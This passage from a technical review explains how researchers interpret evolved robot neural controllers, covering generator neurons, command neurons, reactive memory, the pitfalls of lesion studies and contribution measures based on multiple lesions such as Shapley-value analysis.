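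Even this analysis missed a difference between the two controllers. Both had evolved in a room with a radius of 20 units and walls 15 units high, and the height of the walls determines how bright the centre looks. In the follow-up paper, Cliff and colleagues report that they at first mistakenly concluded that both controllers found the centre by its absolute brightness. To get less specialised controllers, they evolved eight more populations in rooms with walls between 5 and 40 units high, and tested C1 and C2 over the same range as a control. C1 got rapidly worse as the walls dropped below 15 units, but C2 worked about equally well at every height, and better than the controllers that had evolved with varying walls.

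The original explanation fits C1's failure but not C2's success. In an unchanging room, a controller that depends on one particular brightness can look the same as one with a more general method. To explain C2, the researchers had to analyse the robot and the room together. They found that at any wall height, the robot's movements lead it to a stable state near the centre. The claim that C2 uses just one eye may hold only for the original room, since the simplified diagram in the follow-up paper still includes the left eye.

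Changing the height of the walls revealed a difference between the two controllers that other tests would probably not have shown. More runs in the original room would have revealed little, because both controllers already scored close to the best possible from random starting positions. Extra noise would not have exposed C1's weakness either, because C1 could still approach the centre with eight times as much internal noise as it had evolved with.

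### Neurons that switch themselves on

In *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control*, Husbands, Harvey and Cliff (1993) found that nearly all the successful networks they had studied contained neurons that could become fully active with no outside input, which they called generator units. In a recording, a constantly active generator unit looks as if something is stimulating it.

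A generator neuron sends its output back to itself through excitatory loops. If $O_t$ is its output at step *t* and $n_t$ is the noise added at that step, which lies between −*N* and +*N*, then between the limits of 0 and 1

$$O_t = k\,(O_{t-1} + n_t)$$

In these networks, *k* is half the number of loops. Suppose the neuron starts at zero. Sooner or later the noise pushes its output slightly above zero, and if *k* is greater than 1 the loops amplify that output until it reaches 1. To stay there, it has to withstand the most negative noise possible, which gives the condition

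$$k(1-N) > 1$$

With *N* = 0.1, *k* has to exceed 1.11. Two loops give *k* = 1, which is slightly too low, and three give 1.5, which is enough. The loops can also run through other neurons, so a generator does not need a direct connection to itself.

In one robot with only touch sensors, a generator kept the right wheel at full speed and the left at half speed, so the robot drove in a wide circle. When it touched the wall, a veto shut off the generator and the robot turned sharply away. The generator restarted once the contact ended. An observer could easily mistake the circling for a response to the room, perhaps an attempt to keep some distance from the wall. Disconnecting the sensors would show that the circling doesn't depend on them, because the robot would go on circling.

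Switching off the noise made C1 much easier to understand, but it could be misleading here. Without noise or any other input, a generator that starts at zero stays at zero, so an analyst who looked only at noise-free runs might conclude that the neuron did nothing.

In a later generation of the same experiment, the fittest robot alternated between driving straight and circling, as if it had a built-in rhythm. Husbands and colleagues traced this to a neuron whose output wandered at random between about 0.55 and 0.79. The right wheel changed from half speed to full speed at 0.67, and the output kept crossing that value. The network contains nothing that keeps time, although Husbands and colleagues call it a tightly tuned oscillator. Turning off the noise after the robot had started moving would distinguish this behaviour from a real rhythm, which would continue.

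### A neuron that looks like a place cell

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, found neurons that resemble place cells in foraging agents like those in Ruppin's review. The agents' food lies in one corner of the grid. Some agents had an extra sensor that gave their exact coordinates, while the others could sense only their immediate surroundings. None could sense which way they were facing.

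The most successful agents of both kinds switched between exploring, in which they moved in straight lines and ignored items to the side, and grazing, in which they turned to inspect such items and stayed within a small area. Each successful agent had a neuron that was mostly silent in the food zone and active elsewhere, so a map of the neuron's average activity showed the zone as a patch in the corner.

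To find out whether this neuron controlled the agent's mode, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped it, first on and then off, and measured the agent's behaviour over 2,000 runs. For one agent of each kind, the averages were:

| Agent | State of the neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | How often it turned towards an item at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | Normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
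| With position sensor | Clamped on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| With position sensor | Clamped off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |
| Without position sensor | Normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| Without position sensor | Clamped on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| Without position sensor | Clamped off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |

With the neuron clamped on, the agents explored all the time. They found the food zone as quickly as usual but took about four times as long to return after leaving it. With the neuron clamped off, they grazed everywhere and took at least twice as long to find the zone. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues call this neuron a command neuron, biologists' term for a single neuron that sets off a whole pattern of behaviour.

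Clamping therefore shows that the rest of the network uses the neuron's activity, but not what the neuron responds to, because fixing its output overrides its inputs. The clamping results and the activity maps follow the same pattern in both agents. Averaging over more runs would have made the maps sharper but would not have distinguished the two mechanisms.

The two kinds of agent behaved differently when the researchers moved the food zone from the south-west corner to the middle of the northern wall. In the agents with a position sensor, the map stayed the same, so they kept grazing in the old corner and scored almost nothing. In the agents without one, the silent patch moved with the food. With two food zones, these agents grazed in one until food became scarce, then explored until they found the other. The agents with a position sensor still grazed only in the south-west.

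This rules out position as the basis of the neuron's activity in the agents without the sensor, but the neuron might still respond to something else, such as nearby items or the last meal. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues suspected memory because these agents outscored two kinds of memoryless program, one written by hand and one trained by reinforcement learning. They then plotted the neuron's activity against the time since the agent had last eaten. Each meal silenced the neuron at once, after which it gradually became more likely to be active.

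Once the neuron is on, a strong connection to itself keeps it on until a meal inhibits it. It turns back on when the fluctuating input from the rest of the network rises above its threshold, which is about one standard deviation above the mean input. It stayed silent for 4.74 steps on average.

The most convincing evidence comes from replacing the neuron with a simple rule and leaving the rest of the network running. Under the rule, a meal always turns the neuron off. At each later step it comes back on with probability *p* if the agent senses a wall and *q* if it does not. With the best values, *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.1, the agent's fitness was 0.39, on a scale where 1 means eating all the food and no poison. The best evolved agent scored 0.42, and agents that always explored or always grazed scored close to zero. The rule uses only information about meals and walls, so these account for most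 of the neuron's contribution. The remaining difference is larger than the measurement error, so the real neuron probably uses something else as well.

The neuron can only be on or off, and its activity rises smoothly after a meal only when averaged over many runs. In any single run, its silence indicates only that a meal was probably recent, so Aharonov-Barki and colleagues overstate the case when they write that it "remembers" how many steps have passed since the last meal. The neuron's timing also depends on the poison, because the random scatter of items on the grid helps produce the fluctuations that turn it back on. With less poison than during evolution, the neuron's average activity became a poor guide to the time since the last meal, and with none, the agents' performance fell by 10%.

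In the agents with a position sensor, the area where the neuron is silent extends further north when the agent faces north and further east when it faces east. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues describe the neuron as selective for orientation, and they point out that this helps an agent that has left the food zone to turn back. But the agent cannot sense its orientation, so the difference may come from its recent history. An agent just north of the zone and facing north has usually just left it, so a neuron that was merely slow to switch would still be silent there and could produce the same maps.

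Place-like activity also has more than one source in networks that learn rather than evolve. *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration* describes navigating agents that received both visual input and a vector signal for the goal. When the researchers removed one input at a time, some place-like units needed both inputs to keep their firing pattern, while others needed only one. In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026), such units arise in a network that has no information about its location and learns only to predict its next observation.

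### Behaving as if it remembered

The foraging agents without a position sensor have an internal memory, and C1 has a very simple one. C1's sensors receive a fair amount of light during both the tight turn and the wide turn, but it turns in opposite directions because neuron 13 is off during one and on during the other. An internal state that depends on the past seems to be the obvious solution when similar sensory input calls for different responses. A purely reactive controller has no such state, since its output depends only on its present input.

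Reactive controllers, which have no internal memory, can still handle tasks in which identical sensory inputs require different responses. In *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005) compared agents with and without internal memory on a task in which they had to move around to categorise objects. Both kinds coped with the ambiguous inputs, but the agents with internal memory used it, while the reactive agents used the environment as an external memory. The reactive agents could even organise their behaviour around stimuli that were no longer present, especially when their motor output was a nonlinear function of their sensory input.

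An agent's position can hold a record of what it sensed earlier. Suppose a reactive agent moves left when it sees a large object and right when it sees a small one. Once the object has gone, the agent's sensors may receive different input depending on where it moved, so it can respond differently. To an observer it seems to remember the object, although nothing in its network has changed. Nolfi (2002), in *Power and Limits of Reactive Agents*, explains how agents without internal states can solve fairly complex tasks by influencing what they sense. Izquierdo-Torres and Di Paolo (2005), in *Is an Embodied System Ever Purely Reactive?*, describe a reactive controller that succeeds at a task that seems to require internal states.

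In some intermediate cases, discussed by Nolfi, an agent's internal state records its own earlier actions, which can indirectly carry information about the environment. The command neuron of the foraging agents without a position sensor fits this description well. It records that the agent has eaten, and because food lies only in the food zone, an agent that has eaten recently is probably still there.

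*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives a mathematical account of external memory in learning agents. It defines an artifact as something in the present surroundings, such as a footprint, from which an agent's earlier observation can be deduced. The paper proves that an agent needs fewer observations to represent its history when artifacts are present.

Two interventions would help to locate an agent's memory. Moving the agent without changing the state of its neurons would disrupt a memory held in its position, while resetting its neurons without moving it would erase an internal one. A high score is weaker evidence of internal memory, because a memoryless strategy might score as well. The foraging agents outscored the memoryless programs that Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tried, but someone might still find a better one. The main evidence for internal memory in those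 agents is the neuron's response to meals and the experiment that replaced it with a rule.

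## What a lesion shows about the part removed

Lesion studies use the same reasoning as clamping the command neuron. If damaging a part changes an agent's behaviour, the part was doing something, but finding out what takes more work. The answer depends partly on how the experimenter damages it, because "lesion" covers several different operations.

### Ways of removing a part

The simplest lesion deletes a neuron together with all its connections. Setting the neuron's output to zero has the same effect, as long as the other neurons only add up their weighted inputs. In a CTRNN, where outputs run from 0 to 1, an output of zero means the neuron is fully off. The experimenter must fix the output, not the state, because a neuron with a state of zero still has a nonzero output that depends on its bias. In many other networks outputs run from −1 to 1, so zero is halfway between the neuron's two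 extremes.

Experimenters can also replace a neuron's output with random noise, or with its average over normal trials, which keeps the neuron's typical influence but removes its variation. Clamping holds the output at any chosen value, often the maximum. A finer lesion cuts one connection and leaves the neuron's others working. Experimenters can make any of these changes briefly to find out when a part matters, as Beer did when he cut one connection in the circle-catching agent.

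These operations can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neuron. For example, a hypothetical robot should turn when an object appears halfway through a trial. It turns whenever the total input to its motor neuron is above 1. A sensor contributes 0 to this input before the object appears and 0.6 afterwards. Neuron A has a constant output of 0.5 and connects to the motor neuron with a weight of 1. Neuron B connects with a weight of −0.4, and its output is 1 in the first half of the trial and 0 in the second. Both neurons therefore have a mean output of 0.5.

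| Lesion | Motor input before the object appears | Motor input afterwards | Does the robot turn when it should? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| A set to zero | −0.4 | 0.6 | No |
| A set to its mean | 0.1 | 1.1 | Yes |
| B set to zero | 0.5 | 1.1 | Yes |
| B set to its mean | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |

The zero and mean lesions lead to opposite conclusions about whether the robot needs A or B. Setting A to zero does harm because the robot needs A's steady input, but setting it to its mean does not, because A's output never changes and so carries no information about the object. B contributes nothing to the turn, so setting it to zero does no harm. Setting B to its mean does harm only because this adds inhibition when B is normally silent.

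If B's output were replaced with noise that jumped between 0 and 1 at random, the robot would turn in about half of the time steps after the object appeared. Clamping B at 1 would prevent all turning, which B never does in the intact robot.

### From a deficit to a function

When an agent does worse after an experimenter sets a neuron's output to zero, the experimenter might draw four conclusions: that the neuron is active in the intact agent, that the agent needs it, that it is sufficient for the behaviour, and that it performs the function the agent has lost.

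The deficit does show that the neuron was active at some point, because silencing a neuron that is already silent changes nothing. But a controller may not need every active neuron. In *Evolution of Spiking Neural Controllers for Autonomous Vision-Based Robots*, Floreano and Mattiussi describe a Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, whose controller evolved to drive it round an arena with striped walls without getting stuck. The controller's ten neurons communicate by brief pulses, or spikes, and can fire at most 500 times a second. Neuron 5 fired 330 times a second, but when they silenced it the robot behaved as before, with a fitness of 0.22 instead of 0.23. They had expected this, because in their recordings neuron 5's spikes were only weakly related to those of other neurons.

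Whether an agent needs a part depends on the test conditions and the standard of performance. With neuron 4 silenced, the same robot drove almost normally but could not avoid a wall once it was within 3 or 4 cm. A test in the middle of the arena would have made neuron 4 look dispensable.

Lesioning a part cannot show that it is sufficient for a behaviour. To test sufficiency, the experimenter has to activate the part and see whether the behaviour follows, or remove everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Even then, the part is sufficient only together with the body, the surroundings and any remaining neurons.

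The largest inferential step is from showing that a neuron is needed to saying what it does. The invented robot cannot turn without neuron A, but A is not a turn detector, because its output is the same whether or not the robot should turn. Beer similarly argues that if disturbing one element leads to a particular misbehaviour, this is at best evidence that the element has a dynamical role in the behaviour. Identifying a neuron's function also requires evidence about what it responds to, as with the command neuron.

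### Interneuron 10

Interneuron 10, the middle interneuron of Beer's agent, looks useless in the wiring diagram. In tests of 1,000 trials, removing it lowered the average score for avoiding diamonds from 99.38% to 99.18%, and the score for catching circles from 95.08% to 88.77%. Beer thought the difference was small enough to leave the neuron out of the rest of the analysis.

The lower circle score shows that interneuron 10 is active at some point while a circle is falling. Interneurons 8 and 12 excite it strongly, which is easy to miss from the sensor connections alone.

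Whether the agent needs interneuron 10 depends on the standard. Without it, the agent still catches most circles and avoids diamonds almost exactly as well, but its shortfall from a perfect circle score more than doubles, from 4.92 to 11.23 points. Because the scores are averages based on distance, this loss of 6.3 points could come from slightly poorer centring on most trials or from complete misses at a few starting positions. Complete misses seem quite possible, since the intact agent's failures cluster at certain positions. If so, the agent needs interneuron 10 only for some circles.

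Interneuron 10 cannot be sufficient for catching. The two halves of the network are mirror images, so interneuron 10 excites both motor neurons equally, and the agent's speed depends on the difference between them. It also inhibits the left and right members of each pair of interneurons equally. It can therefore strengthen or weaken a movement that other neurons have started, but cannot start one in either direction.

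Removing the neuron affects performance on circles much more than on diamonds, but this does not show that the neuron detects circles. To catch a circle, the agent has to end a series of scans close to the centre, whereas to avoid a diamond it only has to move far enough away. A small disturbance could therefore make the agent miss a circle but still let it avoid a diamond, whatever the neuron responds to.

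Beer's decision to set interneuron 10 aside is reasonable for finding the main mechanism, but it leaves part of the agent's success with circles unexplained. Briefly silencing the neuron at different stages of the fall would be a simple way to find out when it matters.

### The sensors and neurons of a walking agent

Lesions are more informative when the experimenter records how the agent moves as well as its score. In *Evolved Sensor Fusion and Dissociation in an Embodied Agent*, Bongard evolved networks for a simulated four-legged agent that had to walk towards the source of a chemical. The agent had touch sensors in its feet, angle sensors in its shoulders and pelvis, and a chemical sensor at the tip of each of two antennae. Six hidden neurons linked the sensors to eight motors. Each agent had 500 time steps to approach the source at each of four locations, and all ten runs of evolution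 succeeded.

Bongard took the best networks from generations 15, 25 and 50 of one run, set one group of sensors at a time to zero and compared the agent's paths. Without its chemical sensors, the final agent still walked forward but no longer headed for the source. Losing the touch sensors completely disrupted walking in all three generations. Losing the joint-angle sensors made no appreciable difference in generation 15 but partly impaired walking in generations 25 and 50. In the best networks from two other runs, agents without angle sensors walked just as far, though in a different direction. Bongard concluded that touch had driven walking from the beginning, and that the later reliance on joint angles was an accident of that run's history.

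Bongard also set the hidden neurons to zero one at a time. In generation 50, losing neuron 1 or neuron 4 produced much the same paths as losing both chemical sensors, which suggests that these neurons help the agent steer by the chemical signals. The resemblance was weak in generation 25, where it appeared only for neuron 4, and absent in generation 15. Matching paths are better evidence of a neuron's function than a drop in fitness, because many kinds of damage can lower fitness but few would reproduce the same paths.

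The comparison between touch and angle sensors is less secure. A touch sensor gives its maximum signal when the foot is on the ground and its minimum otherwise, so it never outputs zero in the intact agent. An angle sensor outputs zero whenever the joint is in its original position. Some of the greater harm from losing touch may therefore come from replacing the touch signal with zero, a value the controller never normally receives from that sensor. Feeding in touch signals recorded on another trial would help to check this.

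### One network or five

In *(Co)Evolution of (De)Centralized Neural Control for a Gravitationally Driven Machine*, Wischmann, Hülse and Pasemann used lesions to compare centralised and decentralised control of the same robot. The robot is a ring that rests on two rollers and rotates when its five movable arms shift its centre of mass. One network controls all the arms in the centralised design, while each arm in the decentralised design has its own small network with no connections to the others.

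The researchers held each motor neuron at zero in turn and ran 100 two-minute trials from random starting positions. Fitness ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher for faster, steadier rotation. The table gives the mean, with the variance in brackets.

| Motor neuron fixed at zero | Centralised control | Decentralised control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 (0.001) | 0.884 (0.003) |
| 1 | 0.005 (0.000) | 0.740 (0.121) |
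| 2 | 0.702 (0.120) | 0.776 (0.018) |
| 3 | 0.739 (0.060) | 0.671 (0.085) |
| 4 | 0.006 (0.000) | 0.572 (0.185) |
| 5 | 0.579 (0.140) | 0.753 (0.082) |

Under centralised control, losing motor neuron 1 or 4 stopped the robot from working at all, because either lesion disturbs several arms. Motor neuron 4 has a strong connection to motor neuron 1, and the position of arm 1 strongly affects motor neuron 3. The decentralised networks have no such connections, and the ring still turned from many starting positions whichever motor neuron the researchers disabled.

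With motor neuron 2 disabled, the two designs have fairly similar means, but the variance is more than six times as large under centralised control. The centralised ring probably turned well from most starting positions and hardly at all from others, while the decentralised ring turned somewhat less well from nearly all of them.

Under centralised control, the lesion does more damage than the broken motor that Wischmann and colleagues suggest it simulates. If the motor of arm 4 broke, motor neuron 4 would still send its output to motor neuron 1. Cutting only the link between neuron and motor would be a fairer test, and the centralised network might then do better. The comparison also involves only one evolved solution of each kind, and the researchers do not claim that decentralised control is always more robust.

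### Lesions guided by a hypothesis

Lesions can also help researchers reduce a network to its essentials. In *Evolved Neurodynamics for Robot Control*, Pasemann, Hülse and Zahedi (2003) describe how evolution, combined with lesions "guided by an appropriate hypothesis", led to a very small controller that lets a Khepera avoid obstacles. It has two inputs, which carry the average readings of the left and right distance sensors, and two motor neurons, one for each wheel. Each motor neuron excites itself and inhibits the other.

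Pasemann and colleagues attribute the controller's success to hysteresis. Once a neuron has switched, it stays in its new state until its input has moved back well past the point where it switched. The robot can therefore keep turning until it is out of a sharp corner, instead of wavering between left and right.

The researchers then ran evolution again without allowing any internal neurons. The successful networks all had this wiring, and a real robot with such a controller explored its surroundings, avoided obstacles and got out of dead ends. This is direct evidence that the wiring is sufficient, which lesions of a larger network could not have provided, but it applies only to that task. When they kept the controller fixed and evolved more parts to make the robot seek light, the robot stayed near a lamp by rocking backwards and forwards, because the fixed part always drove it at almost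 full speed.

### Dissociations without separate modules

Neuropsychologists study patients who have lost one ability but kept another, a pattern called a dissociation. In apraxia, a disorder of skilled movement, a patient may scratch an itchy nose spontaneously but not when asked. Borrett, Jin and Kwan (2005), in *Evolutionary autonomous agents and the nature of apraxia*, modelled this contrast with simulated Khepera robots in a dark arena. To represent automatic movement, a robot first had to approach four to six lights, each of which stayed on until the robot reached it. It then had to go to the place where a light had flashed for one second. This represented movement on command, because the robot had to keep going without a visible target.

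Borrett and colleagues disabled the connections one at a time and found five agents in which a single cut abolished the response to the flash but not the approach to steady lights. The cut also weakened the slow fluctuations in the neurons' activity. The Hurst exponent, which measures how long fluctuations persist, fell from an average of 1.10 to 0.83, with a statistically significant drop in 24 of the 25 neurons. They link the loss of slow activity to the loss of the response to the flash, the more symbolic of the two movements.

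This could happen even if the two tasks share a mechanism. Going to the flash is probably harder, since robots that could reach only steady lights always evolved before robots that could do both, so damage to a shared mechanism could abolish that ability first. Borrett and colleagues also noticed that the lesioned robots approached steady lights differently from before, often slightly more slowly or by different paths. They point out that careful examination of patients with apraxia also finds deficits in automatic movements.

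Researchers use double dissociations to rule out the possibility that a lesion impairs one task but not another simply because the first is harder. In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs task X but not task Y, and a lesion elsewhere impairs Y but not X. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, note that researchers usually conclude from such results that the two parts contribute independently, but object that the evidence still comes from damaging one part at a time, so it does not show how the parts interact.

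Floreano and Mattiussi borrow this method for their striped arena. When they silenced neuron 2, the robot spun on the spot whatever it saw, and when they silenced neuron 3, it drove more or less straight to the nearest wall. Fitness was close to zero in both cases. They conclude that neuron 2 is responsible for moving straight using vision, and neuron 3 for turning near walls.

But this robot drives straight and turns by the same means. Its left wheel runs forward at a constant speed, and it steers by changing the speed of the right wheel. If one neuron raises that speed and another lowers it, lesioning each in turn could produce the same pair of deficits even if the two neurons don't belong to separate modules. The wiring provides some evidence, independent of the lesions, that neuron 2 has a visual role, since it is the only neuron connected to all six receptors in the middle of the visual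 field.

### Radios and microprocessors

In *The brain as an engineering problem* (1961), the psychologist Richard Gregory warned against inferring a part's function directly from the effect of removing it. If a radio howls when someone removes a resistor, the howl comes from the remaining circuit, which now works differently. It does not follow that the resistor's function was to suppress howling.

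Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Deleting neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect on the score. But cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. A plausible explanation is that without this connection neuron 0 keeps sending signals, but the wrong ones, which harm play more than no signals at all.

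An engineer can find out why the radio howls by following the signals through the circuit, and an analyst can do the same with an evolved network. Gregory's warning therefore applies only to analysts who list deficits without tracing how each one arises.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording show that such a list can explain little even when it is complete. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has about 3,500 transistors and which engineers understand completely. They forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether the processor could still start three games and draw the first picture of each. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one.

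Jonas and Kording consider it "grossly misleading" to call a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that are not specific to any game. They compare the lesion approach to one in a satire by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, in which biologists try to understand radios by shooting metal particles at them and recording which damage causes which fault.

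The counts depend on the kind of lesion and on a coarse test, which records only whether a picture appears. Forcing the transistors off might have given different numbers. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would reveal more if the processor repeated one arithmetic operation, or if the experimenter controlled which instructions it was executing. It would also help to know in advance that processors contain adders, so that one could look for them. Researchers who evolve agents can meet some of these conditions, because they choose the task and can test a specific hypothesis about a small network.

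Fakhar and Hilgetag instead argue from the study that lesioning one part at a time is not enough and that researchers should lesion parts in combination. This helps when parts work together or replace one another, but it does not fully answer the objection, because even an exact measure of how much a transistor contributes to starting Donkey Kong would not show that it helps to add numbers.

### Different places, different inputs

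In a brain, local damage can change activity at distant sites, even sites with no direct connection to the damaged one. Fakhar and Hilgetag call this effect by its medical name, diaschisis. In an agent, the effects of a lesion can also spread through the outside world. A lesioned agent moves differently, so it goes to different places and its sensors receive different signals.

When neuron 2 is silenced, Floreano and Mattiussi's robot spins, and the stripes on the surrounding walls sweep past its camera. When neuron 3 is silenced, the robot ends up at a wall, where its view varies much less. If another neuron became less active after one of these lesions, the cause might be the loss of input from the silenced neuron or the change in what the robot sees.

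In the rolling ring, a lesion can deprive undamaged parts of their usual input. Most of the arms respond to sensors that detect the ring's rotation, so if the ring fails to start rolling, arms that could move stay still. This can happen even under decentralised control, because the arms affect one another through the ring even though their networks are not connected to each other.

The apraxia model has the same problem. Borrett and colleagues calculated the Hurst exponents over the whole 75-second trial, during which the lesioned robots often moved differently. One, for instance, stayed where it was when the flash came. The slow fluctuations may have weakened because the lesion changed the network directly, or because the robot's altered movements changed the light that reached its sensors.

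To separate these possibilities, a researcher could record the sensory input of an intact agent and feed it to both the intact and the lesioned network, with the same starting state and noise. Any difference in activity would come directly from the lesion. However, the lesioned network could no longer change its input by moving, so it could not correct its errors. A lesion that hardly affects a freely moving agent might therefore look serious.

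An agent can still move during a momentary lesion, and its movement changes what it senses. The researcher can limit this effect by comparing the neurons' activity immediately after the lesion with their activity in an intact run from the same starting point. Later differences are harder to interpret because, as Beer puts it, effects "play through the system" and become causes.

### Parts that can replace one another

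A lesion can also cause no deficit even though the part normally contributes to the behaviour. If either of two neurons can do the same job, removing only one won't disrupt the behaviour. This shows that the agent can do without either neuron alone, but both may still contribute when the network is intact.

Floreano and Mattiussi silenced neurons 1, 5 and 6 together to test whether they can replace one another. Silencing any one of them had lowered fitness from 0.23 to 0.22, and silencing all three lowered it to 0.19. This joint loss of 0.04 is only slightly larger than the 0.03 expected from adding the separate losses, and it was measured over only three test runs, so it is weak evidence that they can. The change in behaviour is more informative. Without the three neurons, the robot drove straighter in the open and more jerkily near walls. The researchers suspect that these neurons give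 the network a general boost, and that without it the robot relies slightly more on vision.

Weakening connections gave a clearer result than silencing neurons. With every connection at half strength, the robot could still avoid the walls. Halving only the connections between neurons, or only those from the sensory receptors, left it unable to find its way around. The controller apparently depends on the balance between these two groups of connections, so the harm done by weakening one group depends on the strength of the other.

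## Measuring contributions by lesioning many parts at once

If two neurons can replace each other, an experimenter who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Removing neurons in combination avoids this mistake, but a network of 10 neurons has 1,024 combinations of intact and lesioned neurons, and a network of 19 has more than half a million. To summarise so many test scores, researchers need a rule that turns them into a single number for each neuron, called its contribution. A group at Tel Aviv University developed two such rules and tested them on evolved controllers. Under the earlier rule, the contributions are the numbers that best predict the effects of further lesions. The later rule uses a formula from game theory to divide the network's score among its parts.

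### Contributions that predict new lesions

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, introduced the Performance Prediction Algorithm. The experimenter lesions a random set of neurons, tests the agent, and repeats this with many other sets. Each lesion pattern *m* is a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every intact neuron and a 0 for every lesioned one. $P_m$ is the agent's performance with that pattern, as a fraction of its intact performance. The algorithm gives each neuron *i* a contribution $c_i$, adds up the contributions of the intact neurons, and passes the sum through a curve *f* to get a prediction:

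$$\hat{P}_m = f\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i c_i\Big)$$

The curve can have almost any shape, but it must never fall as the sum grows, because the researchers assumed that losing more of the important neurons never improves performance. The sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs, add up to 1. The best contributions and the best curve are the pair that gives the smallest mean squared error over all $2^N$ patterns:

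$$E = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{m}\big(\hat{P}_m - P_m\big)^2$$

In practice the algorithm works from a small sample of patterns. It has to find the contributions and the curve together, so it improves them in turn:

1. It starts with random contributions.
2. It keeps the contributions fixed, plots measured performance against the sum for each pattern, fits the best line that never falls (isotonic regression) and smooths it. This gives a new curve.
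3. It keeps the curve fixed and adjusts the contributions to reduce the error. This is like training a single artificial neuron whose inputs are the ones and zeros and whose weights are the contributions. It then rescales the contributions.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling.

The curve lets the algorithm handle neurons that can replace each other. It can stay flat when one of them is missing from the sum and drop when both are, so both get credit.

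Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a ten-neuron network that they had built by hand to include cases that could mislead an analysis. They defined the network's performance as the activity of neuron 10. Neurons 4 to 6 had overlapping functions, neurons 2 and 3 together switched neuron 8 into a responsive state, and neuron 9 had no effect on performance although its activity was correlated with it. Ranking neurons by activity gave neuron 9 a high value, and single lesions missed neurons 4 to 6. The algorithm learned from only 64 of the 1,024 lesion patterns, but it assigned a contribution to every neuron that affected performance. On 230 test patterns, its predictions correlated with the measured performance at 0.9978.

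The researchers then analysed three evolved foraging controllers with command neurons. On 100 test patterns for each controller, the correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967. The contributions also agreed with what they already knew. The command neuron had a high value in all three controllers. The motor neurons had values near zero in the agent with a position sensor, but clearly mattered in the other two, whose memory depends on feedback from the motor neurons. To measure this feedback, the researchers cut the motor neurons off from the rest of the network but let them keep driving the agent.

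The correlations are a little less impressive than they look, because the test patterns ranged from almost no damage to almost complete destruction. It is easy to predict that a nearly intact agent will do well and a nearly destroyed one badly. Comparing patterns with the same number of lesions would have been a harder test.

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also used the contributions to measure how far a task is concentrated in a few neurons. Their localisation index is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the largest value it could have:

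$$L = \frac{\mathrm{std}(c)}{\sqrt{(N-1)/N^2}}$$

This score is 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if a single neuron makes the entire contribution. The three evolved controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. The agent with the position sensor scored highest, which fits the near-zero contributions of its motor neurons.

*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) thoroughly tested this algorithm's successor, Functional Contribution Analysis, on evolved controllers. Like the earlier algorithm, it chooses contributions for how well they predict the effects of lesions. The contributions were stable, and they predicted the effects of multiple lesions significantly better than predictions based on single lesions did. The researchers also applied the method to individual connections and identified those that formed the controller's functional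 backbone.

### Where a sum of contributions fails

Ruppin had already reported in 2001 that contributions from single neurons could not accurately describe some of the more complex evolved controllers. Accurate prediction also required contributions from conjunctions, in which particular neurons are intact together.

Suppose an intact agent scores 1. Losing neuron A cuts its score to 0.2, and so does losing neuron B, but losing both brings the score back to 1. Let *T* be the sum of all contributions in the intact network, and *a* and *b* the contributions of A and B. Losing A lowers performance, so *f*(*T* − *a*) is less than *f*(*T*). Since *f* never falls as the sum grows, *a* must be positive, and so must *b* for the same reason. *T* − *a* − *b* is therefore smaller than *T* − *a*, so the predicted score for losing both neurons cannot exceed 0.2, whatever the contributions or the permitted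 curve. The model can produce the recovery if it includes a contribution from the conjunction of A and B. A and B then get negative contributions, and their conjunction gets a positive one large enough to outweigh them.

This pattern is called a paradoxical lesion effect: a second lesion restores what the first had damaged. It also occurs in animals. In the Sprague effect, a cat that has lost some of its vision through damage to the visual cortex on one side partly recovers after a lesion of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain. Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016), in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*, distinguish such restoration from another paradoxical effect, in which damage makes a subject perform better than healthy subjects.

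### Dividing the score among the parts

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, instead used the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed in 1953 as a fair way of dividing what a group earns together among its members. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, amounts to starting with every part lesioned, restoring the parts one at a time and noting how much the score changes as each one comes back. A part's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders of restoration.

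For a network with a set *N* of *n* parts, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the parts in the set *S* are intact. For an order *R*, let $S_i(R)$ be the parts that come before part *i*. Then

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(S_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

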